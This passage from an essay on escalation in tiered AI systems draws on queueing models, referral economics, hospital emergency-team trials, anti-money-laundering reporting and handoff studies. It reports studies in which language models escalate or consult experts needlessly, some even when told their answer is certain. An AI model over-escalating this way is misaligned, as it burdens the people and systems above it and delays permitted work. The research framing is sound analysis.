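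The narrow tier is also harder to measure. The operator sees what happens to the 20,000 cases that are escalated, but the 2,000 misses are among the 980,000 cases that nobody looked at again, about one in 490. To find a hundred of them, reviewers would have to check about 49,000 cases, more than twice the number escalated in a day. Saketos and colleagues show how this can mislead a system that learns its deferral rule while in use. If a few early results make it overestimate how well it handles one kind of case, it stops escalating that kind and never gets the feedback that would correct it. They have the system assume the worst about any kind of case until the expert has reviewed enough of them.

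### What waiting does to the rule

Better flagging usually brings more false alarms too. Say that catching 9,000 unusual cases means flagging 15,000 routine ones, so that 24,000 go up each day, and that the general tier can handle 25,000. It still has capacity to spare, but the queue gets much longer. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with a single server and cases that arrive at random,

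mean time in system = service time / (1 − utilization).

At 20,000 cases a day, utilization is 80 percent and a case spends an average of 5 service times in the system, counting both the wait and the work. Increasing the load by a fifth, to 24,000 cases, raises utilization to 96 percent and the average time in the system fivefold, to 25 service times.

The delay depends on how the operator arranges the queue. Suppose there are 25 general systems that can each settle 1,000 cases a day, or about one every 86 seconds. If each has its own queue, the average case takes about 7 minutes at 80 percent utilization and 36 minutes at 96 percent. If all 25 share one queue, a case waits only when every system is busy, and the average is under 3 minutes even at 96 percent. Pooling therefore shortens the delays caused by ordinary bunching of cases without adding more systems.

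Pooling doesn't help with a correlated surge. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so that a busy minute for one narrow system tells you nothing about the others. A drug recall, which reaches every prescription system at once, breaks that assumption. If 40,000 cases a day come up and the general tier can settle 25,000, the backlog grows by 15,000 each day, however the queues are arranged. The formula no longer applies at all, since no average exists for a queue that keeps growing. By the end of the first day, a new case has more than 14 hours of work ahead of it. (A power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of this kind for Waymo's robotaxis.)

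Recovery time depends on how much spare capacity the general tier had before the surge. A tier that normally receives 20,000 cases a day can clear 5,000 of the backlog daily, so it needs three days to recover from one day of surge. One that normally receives 24,000 can clear only 1,000 a day and needs fifteen. A general tier sized for its average load will be cheap and efficient until the first recall, when it will have little spare capacity to clear the backlog. The extra 20,000 cases may all raise the same question, and the general tier could then answer it once for everybody, but only if someone has designed it to look across cases instead of taking them one by one.

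The surge may also never reach the queue, because copies of one system share their blind spots. The 80 percent figure is an average over many kinds of unusual case. If the copies flag none of one kind, the queue stays short even on a day when many cases of that kind arrive.

When a queue builds up, each question delays every case behind it. Saketos and colleagues add a penalty for this delay to Chow's rule. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and a further 0.03 per round for every waiting case. Without a queue, the system should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. As the backlog grows, the best threshold falls, and when all eight places in the queue are full, the system has to act on its own answer. This policy minimizes the total penalty, but it is also a fail-open design that accepts less certain answers when the experts are busiest.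 It makes sense only if the cases that arrive in busy periods are no more dangerous than the rest. That is true in the model, which draws every case independently from the same mix, but not in a recall, when the cases that fill the queue are the dangerous ones.

*Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) cites a series of studies that link high utilization of human specialists to worse service as well as longer waits. If the general tier's accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent at the higher load, the gain from better flagging in the example would shrink from 950 cases to 500. AI systems don't tire, but an operator short of capacity may give each case less computing time, and the people at the top of the deployment do tire.

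### Gatekeepers and their incentives

So far, the narrow system has followed its designer's escalation rule. Human staff who decide on referrals have their own interests, and *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models the consequences. In the model, a gatekeeper makes an initial diagnosis of each customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it.

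A simplified version with made-up numbers shows when the gatekeeper should try a task before escalating it. Suppose an attempt costs $1 for the gatekeeper and $5 for the specialist, and every task the gatekeeper fails goes to the specialist. The gatekeeper should then try first whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attempt also does $5 of damage, the chance has to be above 60 percent.

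The firm can't enforce this line, because only the gatekeeper knows his own ability and how complex each problem was. It can only base pay on things it can count, such as referrals. Shumsky and Pinker found that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay one for the number of customers served. If gatekeepers differ in ability, a referral rate that suits one is wrong for another. With two levels of ability, the firm can offer two contracts and let each gatekeeper choose the one that suits him, or find a single contract that leads both types to the right decisions.

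The number of escalations reveals little about which cases were escalated. Suppose the operator in the example sets a target of 15,000 escalations a day instead of 20,000. The narrow tier could meet it by escalating the same 8,000 unusual cases and 7,000 routine ones, or by escalating 3,000 unusual cases and 12,000 routine ones and missing 7,000 unusual cases. The operator would record the same saving either way. An AI system doesn't work for a bonus, but its developers train it toward some measure of success, and the company that sells it may earn more when it escalates fewer cases. Pressure on staff can also increase referrals, as in the maternity unit studied in *Gatekeepers at work*, where busy midwives referred more cases to specialists.

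Another problem arises when the two tiers belong to different companies, because the firm that diagnoses a case knows more about it than the firm that might take it over. Garicano and Santos show in *Referrals* that this can prevent efficient referrals at a fixed price, since the buyer has to suspect that the seller is keeping the good cases and passing on the bad ones. Sharing the income from a case can solve this, as can a partnership that agrees in advance on who gets what. A clinic that buys its narrow systems from one vendor and its general system from another should expect some version of this problem.

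Language models respond poorly to being charged for help, the economist's usual remedy for too many questions. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven models answer a question or consult an expert at a stated penalty in points. At the highest penalty, a model scored less for a correct answer from the expert than for its own wrong answer. The models still consulted the expert between 20.8 and 94.1 percent of the time, depending on the model, although all seven could identify the larger of two numbers almost without error.

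In a second experiment, You and colleagues took the decision away from the model and had an outside rule compare the expected scores and choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The result improved for all eight models they tested. A cruder rule, which used only each model's average accuracy and nothing about the particular question, did just as well. The improvement came from comparing the scores correctly, and there was no sign that the models' confidence could identify the questions they would get wrong. Using an outside rule therefore saves money on needless escalation but does little about missed escalation.

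DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found a similar split. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the level at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. This threshold ranged from 53 percent to over 100, which means that some models would mostly escalate even when told a prediction was certain to be correct. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. After they trained one model to work out the expected costs in writing, it made the right choice in nearly every case, including on a kind of task it had not trained on. When they then withheld the stated accuracy, the model made up its own figures, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Developers can evidently teach a model Chow's rule, but supplying it with an accurate *p* remains an unsolved problem.

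### Requiring two approvals

If no single system has a reliable *p*, a designer can ask for a second judgment. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organization's structure combines the errors of members who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Suppose two members judge independently, and each approves 90 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals, so 81 percent of good projects and 4 percent of bad ones go ahead. In a "polyarchy" either member can approve a project alone, so 99 percent of good projects and 36 percent of bad ones go ahead. Which structure is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each one does.

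The same arithmetic applies to the million cases if the narrow tier has a second detector, as good as the first and independent of it. If both detectors must approve a case before the narrow tier may handle it, a flag from either one escalates the case. If both must approve an escalation, the case escalates only when both flag it.

| What sends a case up | Unusual cases sent up | Routine cases sent up | Total | Unusual cases missed |
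|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, its flag | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Two detectors, either flag | 9,600 | 23,855 | 33,455 | 400 |
| Two detectors, both flags | 6,400 | 145 | 6,545 | 3,600 |
| Three detectors, any two flags | 8,960 | 433 | 9,393 | 1,040 |

Requiring two approvals to act removes four-fifths of the misses, but it sends 33,455 cases a day to a general tier that can handle 25,000, so the backlog grows every day even without a surge. Requiring two approvals to escalate nearly empties the queue but almost doubles the misses. Any design that lets a higher tier refuse an escalation, such as the medical system of Kim and colleagues, also tends toward a shorter queue and more misses.

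The arrangement in the last row of the table appears to ease both problems, with about half the misses and less than half the load. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) studies arrangements of this kind and works out the best committee size and the best number of votes to require when each evaluation costs something. Every case here needs three checks instead of one, which small models make affordable. The improvement depends on the three models making their errors independently. Three copies of one model would flag and miss the same cases, so the result would be no better than the first row. Three models trained on much the same text would fall somewhere in between, and an operator can find out where only by testing them on unusual cases that all three might miss and measuring how often they miss them together.

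## Field studies of escalation in hospitals and banks

Hospitals and banks have given their staff deferral rules for decades, and researchers have counted how often staff follow them. Staff both under-escalate and over-escalate, sometimes in the same workplace. Only some of their reasons would apply equally to an AI system.

### The MERIT trial

*Rapid response systems* reports that when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse, the news traditionally passes up through levels of seniority, which can take hours or even days. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team to shorten that delay. Ward staff use a list of danger signs to decide when to call the team, a small group trained in critical care. The ward corresponds to the narrow tier of an AI deployment, the team to the general tier, and the list to the deferral rule.

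The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, tested the idea by randomly assigning 23 Australian hospitals, twelve to introduce a team and eleven to carry on as before. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, report that the twelve hospitals spent four months teaching their staff the calling criteria. They used lectures, videotapes and booklets, attached the criteria to every ID badge and put up posters. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

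Staff in the twelve hospitals called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

Some of the other 70 percent of patients reached help by another route, so they were not all missed escalations. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol of a later trial, reports that staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90 percent of patients who met the criteria to intensive-care doctors, though it doesn't say how promptly. The 30 percent therefore measures how often staff used the new channel, not how often they asked for help. The protocol also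 notes that fewer than half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care had met the criteria. If staff called for 30 percent of those who had, fewer than 15 in 100 patients who urgently needed intensive care were escalated through the new channel.

The trial is weak evidence that the teams are useless. Chrysochoou and Gunn explain that bad outcomes were rarer and hospitals differed more than the investigators had expected, so detecting a 30 percent improvement would have taken over 100 hospitals. Four months of preparation may also have been too short. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports on a single hospital that prepared for twelve months. Its staff called the team 48.7 times per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, and fewer surgical patients died in the long term. Part of the difference in calls is probably because patients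 recovering from major surgery are sicker than the average admission.

Software applies a written threshold every time, so an AI system needs no posters. This would fix the failures caused by people forgetting or ignoring the rule, but it would not help patients who never met the criteria.

### Late calls and the reasons for them

At the university hospital in Bern, staff may call the medical emergency team for a single abnormal sign, such as a systolic blood pressure of 90 or below, or simply because they are worried. In *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025) examined 3,214 patients for whom staff called the team between 2012 and 2019. Half had already met a criterion in the 24 hours before the call. Each hour between the first abnormal sign and the call was associated with 3 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days,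 which compounds to about 43 percent over twelve hours.

The delay may not have caused all of those deaths, because patients who decline slowly differ from those who collapse. The data also leave out patients for whom staff never called, the group an operator would most want to know about. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found that staff at a Portuguese hospital failed to call in time in 22.1 percent of 285 cases. Its records also cover only cases in which staff called.

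Some apparent failures to escalate are deliberate. British hospitals use a score called NEWS-2, which adds up points for vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen level. A total of five or more should prompt an urgent review. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) followed patients on a respiratory unit in Nottingham during evenings and weekends. Of 8,971 scores at or above five, only 6.5 percent led to a review. Many hospitals let experienced nurses decline to escalate, for instance when doctors have already made a treatment plan. One patient can also produce a high score many times. Nurses on the unit also escalated 101 times when the score was below five.

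The nurses seem to have used information that the score ignores. NEWS-2 gives two points for any amount of extra oxygen, but nurses were more likely to escalate when a patient's need for oxygen was rising. Of the reviews, 57.6 percent changed the patient's treatment. The share was lowest, at 38 percent, for scores of five, and Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses may have escalated many of those because the protocol told them to. Nobody knows how many of the alerts that nurses chose not to escalate were real emergencies. Of the patients nobody escalated, 7.3 percent died in hospital, but doctors may have had no further treatment to offer some of them.

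A designer could give a narrow AI system the trends that the nurses noticed. Giving it the nurses' freedom to overrule the threshold is harder, because that freedom is useful only if the system's judgment is better than the threshold.

Interviews reveal other reasons why nurses don't call for help. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, spoke to six nurses at a hospital in Ontario. The nurses feared that colleagues would judge them for an unnecessary call, and found it hard to bypass a doctor who had told them to do nothing. They also hesitated when they thought the response team was busy. The hospital announces calls over a loudspeaker, so a nurse who had heard one twenty minutes earlier might assume that the team was still occupied. Six interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are, and the interviewer belonged to the response team, so some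 nurses may have spoken more politely about it.

Embarrassment and deference have no obvious equivalent in software, although a developer can train a model to be deferential. The loudspeaker does have an equivalent, because a narrow system with access to the queue length may hold back for the same reason as the nurse. A designer who adds a penalty for waiting builds in that reluctance deliberately. Feedback from the general tier could also affect escalation. One nurse said that when the team told them they had been right to call, the next call was easier. If developers train a narrow system on the general tier's responses, each dismissive answer could make it a little less likely to escalate again.

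The nurses can be right to worry that the team is busy. In *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system at a Nigerian teaching hospital* (2025), nobody came for 11 of 95 calls, and those who missed calls said they were busy with other duties. The hospital had created a general tier by posting a rule on the wards, but had not freed anyone to staff it.

### How a full upper tier hides

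*Gatekeepers at work* gives the best field data on workload. It covers 16,355 births at a large British teaching hospital between 2008 and 2013. A midwife looks after each mother and refers her to a doctor if the birth needs forceps, a vacuum pump or an emergency caesarean. The researchers measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife in the three hours before each birth. They then compared very quiet periods (about 0.4 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (about 1.9).

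They split the births by complexity, counting a labor as complex if the hospital had induced it with drugs. Doctor-led deliveries rose from 37.1 to 42.3 percent of complex cases between quiet and busy periods, and fell from 39.6 to 35.8 percent of simple ones. The two changes canceled out across all births, so a manager who watched only the overall referral rate would have wrongly concluded that workload didn't affect midwives' referrals.

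The fall in referrals among simple cases began with an earlier decision about epidurals, injections that block labor pain. A mother who has an epidural needs more of the midwife's time afterward, so busy midwives arranged fewer of them, and the epidural rate in simple cases dropped from 32.0 to 22.8 percent. An epidural also makes a doctor-led delivery about 19 percentage points more likely, so arranging fewer epidurals reduced referrals even though the midwives had not decided to refer less.

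Pressure on the doctors had a clearer effect. When other patients were occupying the operating theater at the time of a birth, a doctor-led delivery was about 10 percentage points less likely. The hospital recorded only the deliveries that doctors carried out, so it is unclear whether midwives asked for doctors less often or asked as often and found nobody free. A manager who sees only completed referrals could therefore mistake a bottleneck in the upper tier for a fall in demand.

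*Gatekeepers at work* cites two studies that found a similar pattern in intensive care. When the unit was full, it admitted fewer emergency patients and discharged others early, and those discharged early were more likely to need readmission. In the maternity unit, by contrast, the researchers found no sign that changes in the midwives' decisions harmed babies. They think that some of the extra referrals in busy periods and some of the epidurals in quiet periods were overtreatment.

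Like the midwives, a narrow AI system could have an incentive to pass on slow cases if its operator rewards it for clearing cases quickly, although it doesn't get stressed when its workload doubles. An overloaded general tier would produce the same misleading record if requests timed out and the narrow systems carried on without an answer. An operator can guard against this by logging every request, including those the general tier refused or never answered, and by breaking down the escalation rate by type of case.

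### Alarms that lead to nothing

Even if staff followed every threshold exactly, they would miss some patients and carry out many reviews for each one they caught. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 264 unplanned transfers to intensive care over a year at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital that uses NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS-2. In 38 percent of them, the patient had not scored five or more in the preceding 24 hours. In a separate year, the wards recorded 12,212 scores of five or more. If staff had treated each one as urgent, they would have carried out about 74 reviews for every transfer that the threshold caught.

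| Threshold | Transfers caught, of 264 | Scores at or above it in a year | Reviews per transfer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 164 (62%) | 12,212 | 74 |
| 7 | 121 (46%) | 4,282 | 35 |

The figure of 74 somewhat overstates the problem, because many high scores came from the same patients. There were about 13 hospital stays with a high score for every transfer caught. A review that doesn't end in a transfer may also have prevented one. Even so, raising the threshold from five to seven halves the work per transfer but misses another 43 patients.

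The misses were also concentrated in particular illnesses. A threshold of five caught 64 of 75 transfers for respiratory failure and 34 of 41 for sepsis. It caught only 6 of 19 for internal bleeding and 2 of 15 for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The average of 62 percent does not show this weakness in detecting acute coronary syndrome, which every AI system using the threshold would share. A single threshold also suits some wards better than others. On the ward for lung, cancer and blood diseases, 25 percent of scores reached five, compared with 4 percent on the ward for orthopedic and ear, nose and throat surgery.

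People who receive many alarms that need no action may start to ignore all of them, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. Torvik et al. and Gonem et al. both warn of it, though neither measured it. AI systems don't tire, but developers could accidentally train them to behave the same way. A general system trained on escalations of which 73 in every 74 needed no action could score well by dismissing nearly all of them.

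The evidence that early warning scores save lives is weak. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2) in healthcare settings improve patient outcomes* (2026), a systematic review, found low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths. The reduction in deaths came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, without a control group. The one cluster-randomized trial in the analysis showed no reduction.

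### Automatic triggers

*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (2024) observes that every failure to raise the alarm depends on individual bedside staff. Industries that need high reliability add a second path so that one failed part doesn't make the whole system fail. Several hospitals have tried this by having equipment alert the response team directly.

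*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, by Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), studies monitors that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the team from two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 percent) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 percent). *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, by Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), describes a Saudi hospital where a wireless network replaced manual scoring and calling. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days.

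Both these studies compared one period with an earlier one, and MERIT shows why that is risky. During MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups of hospitals combined, with no significant difference between the groups. Researchers doing a before-and-after study at one of the hospitals with a new team could easily have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

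Better evidence comes from the American health system Kaiser Permanente. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated a statistical model used there to identify high-risk patients so that response teams can intervene. They compared patients who triggered an alert while the system was in use with similar patients in a comparison group. In Kaiser Permanente's (2020) raw figures, 15.8 percent of the alert group died within 30 days, compared with 20.4 percent of the comparison group, a reduction of more than a fifth. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Escobar and colleagues estimated the reduction at 16 percent, with a margin of error from 10 to 22 percent. The study was not randomized, and Kaiser Permanente also credits better workflows and close collaboration among staff. An automatic trigger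 therefore looks promising when a hospital builds a working response around it, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the trigger alone.

Of the remedies in these studies, this one carries over most directly to AI. A separate monitor can read the same cases as the narrow system and escalate them itself, so the narrow system doesn't have to report its own failures. But the monitor should only supplement the narrow system's own escalations. In Bern, staff "concern" was the most common reason for a call, at 30 percent, and a monitor that reads only vital signs cannot replace it. Patients for whom staff called out of concern were less likely than others to need a higher level of care afterward (34 percent against 56), which suggests that worried staff call for milder cases too. Still, 34 percent is high enough to make these calls worthwhile.

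### Banks that report everything

Over-escalation has gone furthest in banking. American banks must report any activity they find suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency that forwards the reports to investigators. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) describe these reporting systems in Europe and the United States as three-layer hierarchies. The authorities can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

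Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked out what such one-sided penalties do. In his model, a bank examines a transaction and gets a signal that it looks either suspicious or normal. The signal is usually right but never certain. The bank then files a report or stays silent, and the government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed. Write *b* for the chance that a normal-looking transaction is in fact laundering, *I* for the chance that the government uncovers it without a report, *F* for the fine and *c* for the cost of filing. The bank will report even normal-looking transactions when

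*b* × *I* × *F* > *c*.

This is Chow's rule again, with the fine in place of the harm. Suppose that 1 transaction in 100 is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. Then 1 in 12 suspicious-looking transactions is laundering, and about 1 in 890 normal-looking ones. If filing costs $50 and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank gains by reporting suspicious transactions once the fine exceeds $6,000. Above about $446,000, it gains by reporting everything. At that point only 1 report in 100 concerns laundering, and the government learns exactly as much as if the bank had reported nothing. (Actual fines on three banks ranged from $24 million to $50 million, though each covered more than one transaction.)

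The American record up to 2004 fits the model. Fines rose steeply, and the number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. This does not prove that the extra reports caused the decline, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

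Takáts proposes smaller fines, a fee for each report, and a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and the greater chance of being caught will make the same fine put more pressure on a bank to report. The same applies to training narrow AI systems. If an operator checks twice as many of the cases the systems did not escalate, and punishes each miss it finds as severely as before, it doubles the pressure to escalate. The reporting fee would be harder to copy by telling a model the penalty for each escalation, since language models respond poorly to such stated penalties, but a designer can build the penalty into a rule outside the model.

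More enforcement doesn't always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential Italian data to compare banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank screens its transactions, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on how that case turned out. The equivalent for AI would be to audit a sample of the narrow tier's decisions, including cases it was right not to escalate.

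The damage in Takáts's model also depends on how little a report can convey. The bank cannot tell the government how suspicious a transaction looked, so a report about a near-certain launderer is identical to one filed as a precaution. If each report included an accurate estimate of the risk, investigators could start with the worst cases and leave the rest. An AI system can easily attach a risk estimate and the evidence behind it to everything it escalates. The general tier could then handle a lot of over-escalation, provided that the estimate is accurate and the evidence arrives intact.

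## Studies of information lost on its way up

Information about a case can fail to reach the next level in three ways. A summary can leave out what mattered (compression), someone can decide not to pass the information on (withholding), or a badly organized handoff can lead the receiver to miss or misunderstand part of it. Researchers have studied all three among people. Unlike people, an AI system can send the whole record, and how much that helps depends on the kind of loss.

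### Facts that disappear in retelling

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied compression with a version of the children's game of telephone. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, who had not seen the articles and who then discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. Everyone spoke from memory, with no time limit.

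The researchers split the conversations into 61 possible units of information, such as one suspected side effect in mice, and tracked each unit down the chain. In the chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Only 13 reached the next position and 3 reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven units of their own, two of which were among the five in the final message.

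Most of the loss came early. Across all the chains, a unit was most likely to disappear at the first two positions, and after that about one in five disappeared with each retelling. In Williamson's model of hierarchy, the loss is the same at every step, so cutting a deployment from four tiers to two looks well worthwhile. If machine summaries lose information the way these conversations did, most of the loss happens at the first handoff, and even a two-tier deployment loses a lot.

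People seem to have dropped important units about as often as unimportant ones. The researchers sorted the units into categories, including side effects and personal anecdotes, and found no significant difference in how often people dropped each kind.

The tone of the message lasted better than its facts. Moussaïd and colleagues marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. They fitted curves to the counts, which showed that by the tenth position the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24 percent of its starting level and the number of positive ones to about 11 percent. Speakers tended to bend the message toward their own opinion. Listeners then moved toward the message, closing an estimated 45 percent of the gap between its tone and their earlier view. In the researchers' simulations, a neutral message passed among people who all start with the same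 strong opinion ends up expressing that opinion.

Those like-minded chains are the closest match to a deployment in which both tiers run on related models. If a narrow system tends to treat every renewal request as routine, it will write a summary that raises no concerns, and a general system with the same tendency is unlikely to question it. The comparison is limited because the people in the experiment were chatting with strangers and nobody had to act on what they heard.

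Negative statements sometimes spread less well than positive ones. In the game described in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, groups faced a possible disaster and players could signal safety or danger to each other. Players were more likely to signal safety even when a disaster was coming, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings did better in later rounds. A designer therefore can't count on a warning to get through just because it is alarming, especially the first time that kind of event occurs.

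### What people choose not to pass up

A person can also notice a problem, think it important and still say nothing. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in consulting, finance and other industries while studying for a part-time MBA. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. About half felt generally comfortable speaking up, and 23 percent did not feel comfortable at all. The interviewees were few and young, and they answered from memory. The 85 percent includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it doesn't measure what share of problems went unreported.

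Employees most often stayed silent about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned, followed by problems with how the organization worked, at 35 percent. When asked why, 30 percent said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship, and 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing. Three later studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, one in a laboratory and two by survey, found that feeling powerless is also a key factor, according to NYU Stern.

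Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet, 26 said that others knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Having many observers is therefore a weak safeguard if they all have the same reason to stay silent, as copies of one narrow system might.

A narrow AI system can have trouble reporting a mistake by the general tier, even though it has no career to protect. Suppose a patient got worse by following the general tier's bad advice. If the narrow system escalates the complaint as usual, the complaint goes to the system that made the mistake. Milliken and colleagues suggest that organizations create a channel outside the normal hierarchy, such as an ombudsman. In a tiered deployment, a person or a separately built system could receive reports about the general tier.

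The number of levels may matter too. Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts that managers with more levels above them will send more proposals up, because someone else will recheck the doubtful ones. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited all its staff to submit ideas online, and software assigned each idea to a middle manager. Ideas the manager judged relevant to the wider corporation went up to senior managers. Those she judged relevant only locally stayed with her and her peers, and those she judged irrelevant were dropped without further review.

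Across 9,765 assessments, managers in business units with a heavier hierarchy passed fewer ideas to their superiors. One more manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas being passed up. The analysis adjusted for unit size, type of idea and the manager's age, among other things. Hierarchy had no visible effect on which ideas managers judged locally relevant, which suggests that it discouraged them from passing ideas up rather than simply making them judge ideas more harshly.

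However, the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of assessments. The study measured hierarchy for whole business units, and the company had only three main ones, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also had no independent ratings of the ideas, so they used word counts as a rough guide to quality.

They followed up with an experiment on 60 students, each of whom played an employee with one or two superiors. In every round, a student received ten ideas, five of them worth pursuing, and enough money to check six precisely. When passing ideas up was free, a second superior made no significant difference. When students paid a fine for each bad idea they passed up, a second superior reduced the number passed up by about 0.1 per round. When they paid a fee for every idea they passed up, good or bad, a second superior reduced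 it by about 2.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that the trouble of sending an idea to a superior matters far more than the fear of criticism. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because students could avoid the fine by checking an idea first but could not avoid the fee. The researchers also set both charges so that students with two superiors would earn more by sending up fewer ideas. The experiment does show a risk for developers who penalize every escalation equally to reduce needless ones. A model trained that way might escalate fewer important cases too.

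In a deployment with more than two tiers, the middle tier, much like these managers, judges cases that others have raised, and nobody rechecks the ones it rejects. An operator could send a random sample of the rejected cases to the top tier to find out how many the middle tier should have passed on.

### What a structured handoff changed

Even when someone passes a case up, the handoff can go wrong. Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift and often leave out critical information. The I-PASS program gives these handoffs a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists three levels of severity (stable, "watcher" and unstable). Synthesis means the receiver summarizes what she heard, asks questions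 and restates the main tasks.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards in nine American and Canadian hospitals. At each hospital they collected data for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then collected data for six more, in the same months of the year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves. Doctors in training attended a workshop, practiced through role-play and received feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

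| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm to patients | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, though medication errors, the largest group, showed no significant change. Unpreventable harm did not change significantly either, as expected if better handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

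The study had no control hospitals, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway, as it did in the MERIT trial. The three waves and matching seasons make coincidence less likely. The nurses who searched for errors knew whether the program had started, but the two doctors who classified each suspected error did not. Better handoffs alone seem unlikely to explain why errors in taking a patient's history or carrying out an examination fell from 43 to zero.

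The benefit also varied by hospital. At one, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. The combined reduction at the other eight was about 17 percent, compared with 23 percent across all nine. Three hospitals had no significant reduction in errors, even though handoffs improved at all nine.

Later research supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half* reports on a larger study of I-PASS, in which the share of receivers who gave a high-quality synthesis rose from 31 to 83 percent. *Meta analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* pooled 36 studies, all before-and-after comparisons. It found a larger effect on the information in the handoff than on patients' outcomes. It also found signs of publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may be missing. The evidence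 that a fixed structure improves the information people hand over is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm it prevents.

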